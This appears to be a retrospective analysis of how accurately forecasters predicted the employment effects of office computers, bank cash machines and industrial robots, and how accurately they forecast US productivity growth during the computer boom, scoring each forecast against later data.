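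Matthew Drennan of Columbia University studied six office industries, including banking, insurance and business services. He projected their 1970s growth forward to 1990, after allowing for the recession, and assumed that staffing ratios would keep changing as they had between 1970 and 1978. He forecast that clerical jobs in these industries would grow 34 percent, from 3.1 million in 1978 to 4.2 million in 1990. If productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster, they would grow 25 percent, to 3.9 million. In both cases, clerical jobs would grow more slowly than other jobs in the same industries.

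J. David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech made the most pessimistic forecast, using what Roessner called more of an engineering approach. They asked eight experts in banking and eight in insurance about future technology, then estimated how much time it would save on each kind of office task. They expected optical scanning and speech recognition to be in widespread use by 1992 and software that generates itself by 1998. They estimated that by 2000 most clerical tasks would take about 42 percent of the time they took in 1980. They therefore forecast that clerical employment in the two industries would rise slightly until 1990, then fall from 2.2 million to 1.4 million by 2000.

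Hunt and Hunt thought an absolute decline in clerical employment "extremely unlikely" in the foreseeable future. They expected clerical jobs to grow at or slightly below the average rate for all jobs, and said the number of secretaries would definitely increase. They also doubted that anyone could forecast occupations more than ten years ahead.

### What happened to clerical jobs

BLS changed its occupational categories in 1983, so the closest consistent count of jobs runs from 1984 to 1995. The table compares annual growth rates because the forecasts start from different years. It includes cashiers among clerical workers, as the 1982 forecasts did, although BLS later moved them to sales. It also combines secretaries with typists and stenographers, because Leontief and Duchin's group of nearly five million "secretaries" is too large to contain only secretaries.

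| Growth per year, percent | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | BLS, 1982–95 | BLS, 1984–95 | Actual, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers, with cashiers | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Bank tellers | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cashiers | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

BLS and Hunt and Hunt were right about total clerical employment, and Leontief and Duchin were badly wrong. But the most accurate forecast would have been to ignore office computers and assume that clerical jobs would grow at the rate BLS projected for all jobs. That rate was 1.9 percent a year, the same as the actual growth in clerical jobs.

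The same baseline is much less accurate for individual occupations. Relative to it, Leontief and Duchin's forecast has a skill score of 0.66 for the secretarial group, compared with only 0.16 for BLS's 1982 projection. BLS scores higher for cashiers, 0.57 to 0.33, and both do worse than the baseline for tellers. Leontief and Duchin's worst forecast was for office-machine operators, a group made up of computer operators, data-entry keyers and operators of copying and mailing machines. The group grew by about 20 percent between 1984 and 1995, while their model projected that it would shrink by nearly three-quarters.

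Leontief and Duchin's assumption about word processing looks more accurate than Hunt and Hunt thought, at least for typists. The number of typists fell 28 percent between 1984 and 1995 while total employment grew 22 percent, so typists' share of all jobs fell by 41 percent. Leontief and Duchin had expected a labor saving of 56 percent by 1990. Secretaries' share fell by only 8 percent, compared with an expected saving of 22 percent. Secretaries did many things besides typing, and some typists probably became secretaries.

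The number of secretaries, typists and stenographers fell from about 4.9 million in 1983 to 3.3 million in 2000, according to the Census Bureau's household survey, which asks workers rather than employers about their jobs. Hunt and Hunt were wrong to be confident about secretaries, and even Leontief and Duchin, who forecast a modest decline, seem to have underestimated it. But the number of clerical workers and cashiers combined rose from 18.4 million to 21.7 million, so the prediction that total clerical employment would not fall still held. These national totals can't be used to judge Drennan's forecast, which covers only six industries.

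In 2023 BLS's employer survey counted about 18.5 million office and administrative support jobs. The total rises to roughly 26 million, a little below the comparable 1995 figure, if we add cashiers and the stock clerks and teachers' aides whom BLS had since moved to other groups. The number of typists had fallen from 922,000 in 1984 to below 50,000. Clerical work's share of all jobs had fallen from about 21 percent in 1995 to 17 percent.

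Which forecast was more accurate therefore depends more on the occupation than on the date. For clerical work overall, BLS was more accurate than Leontief and Duchin in both 1995 and 2000, although its lead narrowed as growth slowed. For secretaries and typists, Leontief and Duchin were more accurate in 1995, and their lead had grown by 2000. None of these forecasts extended to 2023, but by then the decline in typing that Leontief and Duchin had expected was almost complete.

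### Bank tellers and cash machines

Roessner's figures also imply a forecast for tellers, so the forecasts can be compared directly. Multiplying his forecast of clerical jobs in banking by the tellers' share gives 411,000 tellers in 1980, 469,000 in 1990, 411,000 in 1995 and 290,000 in 2000. The actual number in 1995 was 545,000.

| Forecast | Tellers in 1995 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | 404,000 | −26 percent |
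| Roessner | 411,000 | −25 percent |
| BLS, from 1982 | 613,000 | +12 percent |
| BLS, from 1984 | 522,000 | −4 percent |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its projected growth in teller jobs from 30 percent to 5 percent when it moved the starting year from 1982 to 1984, which made the forecast much more accurate. Hunt and Hunt called the outlook for tellers "extremely cloudy" and did not take a side. Customers mostly used cash machines for withdrawals, and nobody knew whether they would stop using tellers for everything else. Deregulation was also letting banks offer more services, and tellers had risen from 26 to 30 percent of bank employees between 1970 and 1978.

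Cash machines let each branch manage with fewer tellers, but by Autor's figures the growth in the number of branches offset most of that reduction. Leontief and Duchin allowed for small banks being slower to install the machines. But their model had no link from costs to output, so it could not predict that banks would open more branches when branches became cheaper.

Roessner's forecast for 2000 was much worse than his forecast for 1995. BLS still counted about 500,000 tellers in 2000, over 70 percent more than he had expected. The large decline came after 2010, when customers moved to online and phone banking and banks closed branches. Teller employment did not fall to Leontief and Duchin's figure for 1995 until around 2020. About 350,000 tellers remained in 2023, still more than Roessner had forecast for 2000. The pessimists correctly predicted a decline, but most of it came from a technology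 they had not modeled.

### BLS's own record

BLS has evaluated its projections since the 1960s. *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (Carey and Kasunic 1982) called BLS's clerical projections for 1980 fairly accurate. But *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999) compared five rounds of projections and found that the errors in clerical growth were all in the same direction.

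| Period | Clerical growth, projected | Clerical growth, actual | All jobs, projected | All jobs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 (includes sales) | 26% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 1960–75 | 51% | 57% | 33% | 31% |
| 1968–80 | 35% | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| 1980–90 | 20% | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| 1984–95 | 11% | 21% | 15% | 22% |

Clerical employment grew faster than BLS projected every time. General economic growth does not explain this, because clerical jobs also did better relative to all jobs than BLS had expected. The 1980–90 result is less certain, because Rosenthal's separate figure for the error in the level of clerical employment has the opposite sign. In the 1984–95 round, BLS said it expected the rapid spread of computerized office equipment to slow clerical growth. Clerical growth did slow, but the number of bill collectors, adjustment clerks and teachers' aides, among others, increased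 much faster than projected.

More elaborate methods did not make the projections more accurate. For the 1960–70 round, BLS analysts mostly extrapolated past employment or used simple regressions on population. Rosenthal found that this round was the most accurate for major occupational groups, and the rounds for 1980–90 and 1984–95, which used a detailed model of industries and occupations, were the least accurate. This comparison is not a direct test of the methods, because some decades are easier to forecast than others, but it fits the results for 2014–24, when BLS projections were barely more accurate than assuming that every occupation would keep its share of employment.

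BLS was also reluctant to project that an occupation would shrink. Of the 348 occupations it could check for 1984–95, 117 lost jobs, but it had projected a decline for only 37 of those. It projected 3.5 percent more typists by 1995, but there were 28 percent fewer. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, noted that BLS analysts had expected industries to use fewer typists but underestimated the reduction. BLS underestimated growth in clerical work as a whole but overestimated employment of typists, the clerical occupation that word processors affected most. It later changed its procedures, and its projections for 1996–2006 had 125 occupations declining, compared with 39 in the 1984–95 round.

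## Industrial robots

Hunt and Hunt made a forecast about factory robots three years before their book on clerical work. They defined a robot as a manipulator that its users can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, spray painting or loading a machine. Most robots at the time were stationary arms with no sense of sight or touch, and they failed if a part arrived in the wrong position. News magazines were nevertheless announcing a robot revolution, while US unemployment was above 10 percent.

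### From robot sales to jobs

Forecasters in the early 1980s usually added up robot sales to get the number in use, then multiplied that number by the jobs each robot would replace. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, began with the trade association's count of 4,700 US robots at the end of 1981. They estimated that American producers sold about 2,100 more in 1982, bringing the total to roughly 7,000. They expected between 50,000 and 100,000 by 1990.

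That range implies growth of about 30 to 40 percent a year for eight years. From 6,800 robots, growth of 30 percent a year would give 55,470 in 1990, and 40 percent would give 100,354.

Sales figures were also easy to misread. Industry experts surveyed by the University of Michigan expected robot sales of nearly $2 billion in about 1990, at an average price of $30,000. Hunt and Hunt estimated that this meant only about 33,000 robots a year, because almost half of the money would pay for other equipment in the same installations. Dividing total sales by the average price would give over 60,000.

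Hunt and Hunt estimated their own range industry by industry to avoid relying on a single growth rate. Carmakers' announced plans added up to almost 20,000 robots by 1990. General Motors planned to increase its robots from 302 in 1980 to 14,000. Hunt and Hunt allowed for an error of about 25 percent in either direction, which gave 15,000 to 25,000 robots in the car industry. They had much less information about other manufacturers, which they estimated would have 35,000 to 75,000.

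Hunt and Hunt then estimated how many jobs each robot would eliminate. Robots were no faster than people, and the companies they interviewed said that one robot replaced one worker per shift. Few factories ran three shifts, and a robot that worked only one would rarely pay for itself, so Hunt and Hunt assumed two shifts and two jobs per robot. At that rate, 50,000 to 100,000 robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs. They expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, about one for every three eliminated. More than half of the new jobs would be for engineers and technicians.

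Even 200,000 jobs was only about 1 percent of national manufacturing employment in 1978. Hunt and Hunt calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year would eliminate 4.6 million manufacturing jobs by 1990 if output did not grow. But they expected the losses from robots to be concentrated, with robots taking 15 to 20 percent of welding jobs and 27 to 37 percent of painting jobs in the car industry. They thought normal turnover would let carmakers avoid most layoffs, and that the burden would fall on young and inexperienced people looking for their first factory job.

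### The rival forecasts

Other forecasts of job losses were far higher. The economist Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers would probably be displaced as factories installed robots and production moved abroad, many of them in the mid- to late 1980s. He did not say how many of these jobs robots would take. Ten million was more than half of all US manufacturing workers. If each robot replaced two workers, displacing ten million with robots alone would have required five million robots, about as many as the whole world had in 2025. US manufacturing employment was slightly higher in 1990 than in 1982.

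Marvin Cetron, a professional forecaster, and Thomas O'Toole, a journalist, were just as extreme about job creation. They predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by then, or one for every ten technicians. Newsweek published an estimate that another 800,000 people would be making robots, more than the number who made motor vehicles in 1982.

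Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University were more careful. Ayres had trained as a physicist, and both worked in engineering and robotics departments. They asked companies that used robots what share of the work in 32 occupations robots could do, and received 16 responses. They concluded that robots already on sale could theoretically replace about 1 million machine operators, and that robots with simple sight or touch could replace 3 million of the 8 million existing operators. They said this would take at least 20 years. They thought more sophisticated robots might conceivably replace almost all operators in manufacturing by 2025.

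Their figures of 1 million and 3 million were estimates of technical potential, with no date by which employers would buy the machines. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, expected the transition to programmable machines to continue for many decades. Hunt and Hunt blamed misreadings of the Carnegie Mellon work for some of the confusion in the press. The suggestion about 2025 was wrong, since American factories still employ millions of production workers.

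Paul Aron of the investment firm Daiwa Securities expected US sales of 21,575 robots in 1990. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published his paper in a workshop report on the social effects of robots. Hunt and Hunt calculated that his sales figures implied a stock of 94,000 to 95,000 robots.

### How many robots there were in 1990

The available count closest to the end of 1990 is 37,000 robots, which the Associated Press reported in *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (September 1991). The table uses this count to score the forecasts that Hunt and Hunt made or collected.

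| Forecaster | Background | US robots in 1990 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | Economists | 50,000–100,000 | +35 to +170 percent |
| Robot Institute of America | Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | +103 to +170 percent |
| Paul Aron | Investment firm | 94,000–95,000 | about +155 percent |
| Laura Conigliaro | Investment analyst | 122,000 | +230 percent |
| Joseph Engelberger | Robot manufacturer | 150,000 | +305 percent |
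| University of Michigan survey | Mostly companies using robots | 150,000 | +305 percent |

All of these forecasts were too high. The low end of the two economists' range came closest, but the range was very wide, and they had said that no point within it was more likely than another.

Hunt and Hunt's own book contained the data for a better forecast. To temper expectations, they pointed out that the number of digital computers in the United States had grown by about 25 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, while numerically controlled machine tools, the technology most similar to robots, had grown by only 15 percent a year. They doubted that robots would spread much faster than earlier factory technologies, but forecast growth of 30 to 40 percent a year. The actual rate was about 23 percent. Applying the computer growth rate to 7,000 robots gives about 41,700 in 1990, an error of 13 percent.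 Against that baseline, even the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range has a skill score of about −1.8.

Later trade-association estimates show roughly how late the robots were. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), published that January, put the number at work in the United States at 53,000, and Assembly Magazine's *North American Robot Suppliers Almost Set Sales Record* (2001) put it at about 110,000. Assembly Magazine reported 158,000 for 2005. The stock therefore reached the bottom of Hunt and Hunt's range about four years late and the top about nine years late. It reached Engelberger's 150,000 around 2004. A 30 percent allowance for timing errors gives an eight-year forecast less than two and a half years of leeway, so all of these forecasts fail.

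### Why sales stalled

A weak economy does not explain the shortfall. Hunt and Hunt assumed economic growth of 2 percent a year in their low forecast and 3.5 percent in their high one. The economy grew by about 4 percent a year between 1982 and 1990, yet the number of robots was still below the low forecast.

Carmakers were a large part of the problem. The Associated Press reported that GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in the United States, lost $90 million in orders when its customers in the car industry ran short of cash and sales. Its revenue fell to a low of $103 million in 1987 before recovering to $223 million in 1990. Nearly two-thirds of the robots in General Motors' plan were due after 1985, so Hunt and Hunt had relied on spending that the company could easily postpone.

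The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* gives other reasons. Early American robots were often too complicated, and buyers expected unrealistic productivity gains. Much of the older machinery in American factories did not work well with robots. Japan, Sweden and West Germany had developed robots to cope with labor shortages, but American manufacturers could hire semi-skilled workers for less than a robot cost.

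The US robot market was roughly flat between 1984 and 1989, growing from $314 million to $332 million, though forecasters had expected it to reach about $2 billion by 1990. Shipments of US-made robots fell by a third, from $225.5 million to $150.6 million, while imports more than doubled, from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. The loss of market share to foreign producers meant fewer American jobs in robot making. Hunt and Hunt had estimated that about 2,000 Americans made robots in 1982, and in 1989 the surviving companies employed 1,345.

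Hunt and Hunt had foreseen many of these obstacles. They noted that companies wanted robots to pay for themselves within two or three years, that experienced engineers were scarce, and that the robot usually accounted for less than 40 percent of the total cost of an installation. They seem not to have lowered their forecast enough to account for these obstacles. The forecast also included 9,200 to 23,800 assembly robots, although they wrote that robots could not yet do most assembly work reliably at a reasonable cost. Without the assembly robots, the bottom of their range would have been 40,800, close to the actual figure.

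They probably also overestimated how quickly robots would spread beyond the car industry. They forecast that 70 to 75 percent of robots would be outside it by 1990. In 2025 the car industry still bought more than a third of new US robots, 13,500 out of 38,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

### Robots and local employment after 1990

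Robots became much more common after 1990, and economists could start measuring their effects instead of asking companies how many workers a robot would replace. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo produced the best-known estimates for the United States. Their results surprised people, partly because the two economists had described a future in which humans came out ahead just a year earlier, as Miller (2017) recalled in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs*.

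Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each one, so they calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local employment × the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

An area's exposure here is the increase in robots per thousand workers in each industry, weighted by the industry's share of local employment and summed, rather than the share of an occupation's tasks that a machine could do. Suppose car plants employ 20 percent of an area's workers and add 8 robots per thousand workers, while no other industry adds any. The area's exposure is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 robots per thousand workers. An area without car plants has an exposure of zero. If robots reduce employment, employment should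 grow less in the first area than in the second.

An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, much as the study of Chinese imports had used data from other countries. This method cannot rule out that something else was damaging the same industries on both continents. But the exposed areas had not been on a different path from other areas between 1970 and 1990, and the results barely changed when they left out Detroit or allowed for Chinese imports. The study's American robot data are a weakness, because they were broken down by industry only from 2004, and three years of growth had to be scaled up to cover the whole period.

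Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other areas. The United States added about 120,000 robots, or one per thousand workers, between 1993 and 2007. The estimate implies about 750,000 fewer jobs, or six per robot. Most of the decline was outside manufacturing, in businesses such as shops and construction firms whose customers had less money to spend.

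The figure of six does not apply directly to the whole country, because robots in Michigan make cars cheaper for buyers in Texas, who then have more money to spend on other things. A comparison between Michigan and Texas misses that gain because it measures only the difference between them. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to account for this, and estimated that robots reduced national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The employment loss is about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The national figure is much less certain than the local one because it depends on assumptions such as a 30 percent cost saving from robots and a robot that does the work of three people.

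The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the robot industry, said the research was wrong (Crowe 2020, *Robots vs. jobs*). Evidence from other countries is a more serious reason to doubt that the American results apply everywhere. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and raised wages, with no significant effect on total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Both studies can be right, because a comparison between industries misses jobs lost in places like a shop near a car plant, and those losses are a large part of the American estimate.

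Germany uses more robots per worker than the United States, and the usual expectation about displaced workers held up better there. *German Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2017) estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, the same number Hunt and Hunt had assumed in 1983, but that new service jobs fully offset this loss. Workers who already had factory jobs mostly kept them, often by moving to new tasks in the same plant, while young people found fewer openings. Hunt and Hunt had predicted this pattern for the United States. Different labor institutions may explain why it appeared so clearly in Germany.

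### The projection to 2025

The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. In a summary published the same year, Acemoglu and Restrepo combined this range with a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) scenario in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. They forecast that, under this scenario, the share of Americans with a job would be 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points lower in 2025 than without the additional robots, and wage growth over the decade would be 1.3 to 2.6 percent lower.

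The forecast of the world total was good. According to the summary, the world had 1.5 to 1.75 million robots at the time and could have 4 to 6 million by 2025. The actual figure was 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock roughly tripled, so its growth fell between BCG's aggressive scenario and a more conservative one that Acemoglu and Restrepo included in 2020.

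The effect on US jobs, however, depends on the number of robots in the US. The published paper translated the aggressive scenario into 5.25 more robots per thousand US workers, which in effect assumed that the US stock would also quadruple. ForexLive's *Robotic Industries Association reports on robot orders* gives a count of just over 260,000 US robots in early 2016, or about 1.75 per thousand workers. Adding 5.25 per thousand, three times as many, would have brought the stock to about 1.04 million.

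There were 393,700 robots in US factories in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). Companies installed another 38,000 in 2025, which would bring the total to about 432,000 if they retired none. The United States therefore added at most 172,000 robots, compared with 780,000 in the scenario. This gap is too large to be explained by the two counts coming from different organizations. Most of the growth was in China, which installed 59 percent of the world's new robots in 2025, as Popa (2026) reported in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*.

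Given the actual increase in US robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that robots reduced employment by only about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. They took their robot scenario from consultants, but they chose to apply it to the United States. That choice made the predicted loss more than four times too large, even if their estimate of the jobs lost per robot was exactly right.

That estimate is harder to check. The share of American adults with a job was about the same in 2025 as in 2015, but nobody knows what it would have been without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later results are a better test. When they moved the end of the study period from 2007 to 2014, the local loss fell from six jobs per robot to about four, while the effect on wages grew by around 40 percent. They suggest that wages kept falling in the exposed areas and some of the jobs came back. If so, the 2017 projection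 probably overstated the lasting loss of jobs per robot and understated the loss of pay.

Hunt and Hunt's error can also be divided between adoption and jobs lost per robot. If they were right that each robot eliminated two jobs, the 37,000 robots in use around 1990 had eliminated 74,000, and the whole error in their forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 came from adoption. If each robot instead reduced national employment by 3.3 jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for a later period, the total was about 122,000. That is within Hunt and Hunt's range, but only because forecasting too many robots would have offset forecasting too few jobs lost per robot. The two per-robot figures also measure different things, since Hunt and Hunt counted the jobs that robots took over in factories, while Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the change in employment across the whole economy, including at shops that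 lost customers and businesses that gained them.

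## Computers and national productivity

American companies spent heavily on computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but the country's productivity grew slowly. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years before 1974. It then grew about 1.5 percent a year until the mid-1990s, according to CBO (2023), the Congressional Budget Office's audit of its own forecasts. In 1987 Robert Solow, one of the two economists on the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

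### What computers add to growth

Economists estimate the direct effect of computers with growth accounting, which divides growth among labor, each type of capital and TFP. For computers the calculation is roughly

contribution to growth ≈ computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

If computers account for 1 percent of national income and the stock of computers grows 20 percent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. The calculation for labor productivity uses the growth of the stock per hour worked.

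Computers account for a larger share of income than of the capital stock because they lose value quickly, and companies must recover that loss. Suppose a company wants a 5 percent return. A $1,000 computer that loses 30 percent of its value in a year must bring in about $350 that year, while a $1,000 building that loses 3 percent must bring in only $80.

Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, treated information technology (IT), meaning hardware, software and communications equipment, separately from other capital. IT can raise labor productivity by raising total factor productivity (TFP) or by increasing the amount of IT capital per hour worked. When chipmakers get more computing power out of the same workers and factories, TFP rises. Chips then get cheaper, so other companies buy more equipment, and IT capital per hour rises.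 A company whose new computers earn just enough to cover their cost adds to capital per hour but not to TFP. TFP rises further if the company also reorganizes, for example by linking its cash registers to its inventory system. Reorganization can take years, which is the basis of both Paul David's comparison of computers with electric motors and the more recent "productivity J-curve".

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, calculated in 1994 that computers, which were only about 2 percent of the business capital stock, had been adding about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. That largely answered Solow, since a contribution that small could not have offset a slowdown of 1.3 points.

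The estimate was right about the 1980s but a poor guide to the 1990s, because computers' share of income and the growth rate of the computer stock can both change. If the share doubles to 2 percent and the stock grows 30 percent a year, computers' contribution to annual growth triples to 0.6 percentage points. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2000 that hardware's contribution had risen by a similar amount, from about 0.25 points a year in the early 1990s to about 0.6 between 1996 and 1999.

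### The acceleration after 1995

Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. According to CBO, it averaged more than 3 percent a year for nearly a decade from 1997. Economists argued about how much of the pickup came from computers and whether it would last.

Oliner and Sichel attributed most of the late-1990s acceleration in productivity to IT. So did Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who had earlier doubted that computers did much for TFP outside the industries that made them. Anderson and Kliesen report that both teams attributed about three-fifths of the acceleration to capital per hour, and about 80 percent of that to IT. Both also attributed about half of the TFP gain to better semiconductor manufacturing. Using IT therefore explains 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8) of the acceleration and making it explains another 20 percent, or about two-thirds in total.

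Robert Gordon of Northwestern University disagreed, arguing that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90 percent of the economy once he allowed for the business cycle. Companies usually get more output from each worker in a boom, so on this view some of the gain would disappear in the next recession.

Productivity growth rose when the recession came in 2001, which was strong evidence against the cyclical explanation. Gordon had already raised his estimate of the trend from 1.85 percent a year in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000, partly because of changes in the national accounts. With this new evidence, he raised it to 2.5 percent in 2003. Growth slowed again two or three years later.

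The other two teams also forecast productivity growth. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel used a model of steady growth to project 2 to 2.75 percent a year, and concluded that much and possibly all of the improvement could last. Jorgenson, Stiroh and Mun Ho projected about 2.2 percent a year for the next decade, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 2.9 percent. Actual growth between 2002 and 2011 was about 2.4 percent a year, within both ranges. But much of that growth came in the first three years, and both teams were trying to forecast a lasting trend. By 2006 the trend was well below what either team had thought most likely.

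### Forecasts from 1997, 2001 and 2004

Three sources have published long-run productivity forecasts often enough for their accuracy to be checked. CBO produces the projections that Congress uses for the budget, and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) produces the president's. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) asks private and academic economists each winter to forecast average productivity growth over the current year and the next nine, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* page.

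Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts from each year's original publications, along with the productivity figures available at the time. The table compares forecasts from three different years with average growth over the previous ten years, as published at the time, and actual growth over the next ten. The actual figures are rounded from BLS's revised series, and a different starting quarter could change them by a tenth or two of a percentage point. CEA's forecasts usually covered less than ten years.

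| Made in early | CBO | CEA | SPF average | Previous ten years, as then published | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The 1997 forecasts of productivity growth were about half the actual rate or less. Individual economists did no better. That year Alan Blinder of Princeton, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1 percent a year, the average of the previous 23 years. In its 1996 report, the Council of Economic Advisers had forecast growth of 1.2 percent a year from late 1995 to the end of 2002. By the figures available in early 2004, growth from 1996 to 2002 averaged 2.7 percent a year.

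However, forecasters were working with very inaccurate data. Kishor, in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, notes that the first official estimate of 1996 productivity growth was 0.8 percent, and that later revisions raised it to 2.7 percent. The forecasts made in 1997 were optimistic relative to the statistics available at the time. Extending the published ten-year average would have given a forecast of 0.7 percent, and relative to that baseline, CBO's forecast has a skill score of 0.25 and the SPF's has 0.35.

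One of the revisions came partly from a change in what counts as output. Until 1999 the national accounts counted business purchases of software as a cost of production, like electricity, and left them out of GDP. Statisticians then reclassified them as investment. CBO raised its ten-year forecast of GDP growth from 2.3 percent in January 1999 to 2.8 percent a year later, and about 0.3 points of the increase came from the revised accounts. Its forecasters had become more optimistic about the economy, but by less than the full increase suggests.

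The 2001 forecasts were about right on productivity but much too high on GDP growth. CBO projected in January 2001 that GDP would grow 3.0 percent a year through 2010, and the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey expected 3.3 percent. Actual growth was about 1.7 percent. Output growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, and hours fell. The country had fewer payroll jobs in 2010 than in 2000, after two recessions that no ten-year projection had included. Part of the decade's productivity growth came from the second recession, when companies cut hours faster than output.

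By 2004 the forecasts were too high by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Forecasters expected productivity growth to slow, but by less than it did. The White House budget office's *Analytical Perspectives*, published in early 2005, said that the administration and most other forecasters expected productivity growth to slow from its "torrid pace" but remain strong.

Agencies that needed productivity forecasts for other purposes shared this optimism. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumed in its 2004 energy outlook that productivity would grow 2.25 percent a year until 2025. CBO's averages imply growth of only about 1.7 percent a year through 2022.

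CBO spent years lowering its estimates of what the economy could produce at full employment. In 2005 it expected this potential output to grow 58 percent between 2000 and 2015. By 2015 it had cut the figure to 38.5 percent, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*. Its estimate of annual potential growth for nonfarm businesses fell from 3.43 to 2.45 percent. Slower productivity growth doesn't account for all of the reduction, because the labor force also grew more slowly after 2005.

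### Why forecasters were late

These forecasts look like extrapolation, and Edge and colleagues tested that directly. They asked whether a simple rule that used nothing except past productivity growth could reproduce what the economists had said. Each year, the rule moves the estimate of the trend part of the way toward the latest figure:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

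If a forecaster believes productivity's trend growth rate is 1.5 percent and productivity grows 3 percent this year, the new estimate of the trend is 1.5 + 0.115 × (3 − 1.5), or about 1.7 percent. The 0.115 comes from earlier statistical work on how often the trend shifts. It implies that the random variation in a typical year is about eight times as large as the typical yearly movement in the trend, so a careful forecaster should mostly ignore one good year.

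The rule closely tracked changes in the SPF forecasts, including small dips in 1997 and 2002. It also roughly followed CEA's forecasts in the late 1970s, after the earlier slowdown. CEA forecast trend growth of 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977. It did not lower its forecast to 1.5 percent until 1979, about five years after growth had fallen to that rate.

A forecaster who follows this rule needs almost six years to close half the gap after the trend changes, and nine years, about the length of the computer boom, to close two-thirds of it. The estimate is therefore highest just as the boom ends, which is how the same method could produce forecasts that were far too low in 1997 and too high in 2004.

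The rule also helps separate errors caused by bad data from errors caused by slow learning. It puts trend growth in 1997 at 1.0 percent using the figures published at the time, and at 1.7 percent using the figures available in 2004. Productivity grew 2.7 percent a year over the following decade. Bad data therefore account for about 0.7 percentage points of the rule's 1.7-point error, and the other point would have remained even with the better statistics.

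Economists did not necessarily ignore technology. In January 2001 CBO said that it and other forecasters had raised their projections mostly because they increasingly believed that IT would keep stimulating investment. But they came to believe this only after the productivity figures had improved, and a rule that used no information about computers would have raised the forecast at about the same time. Most of these economists do not seem to have based their numbers on an adoption forecast, so the record is weak evidence of whether they expected computers to be adopted slowly.

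The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) would have made more accurate forecasts if they had given less weight to recent years. In the data available at the time, productivity had grown about 2.0 percent a year from 1948 to the start of 1997, and about 2.3 percent a year from 1948 to either 2001 or 2004. A forecaster who simply used those long-run averages would have missed by about 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 for CBO and CEA and 0.8 for the SPF. Three dates are too few to establish that this is a good method, and it would have failed badly in the 1970s.

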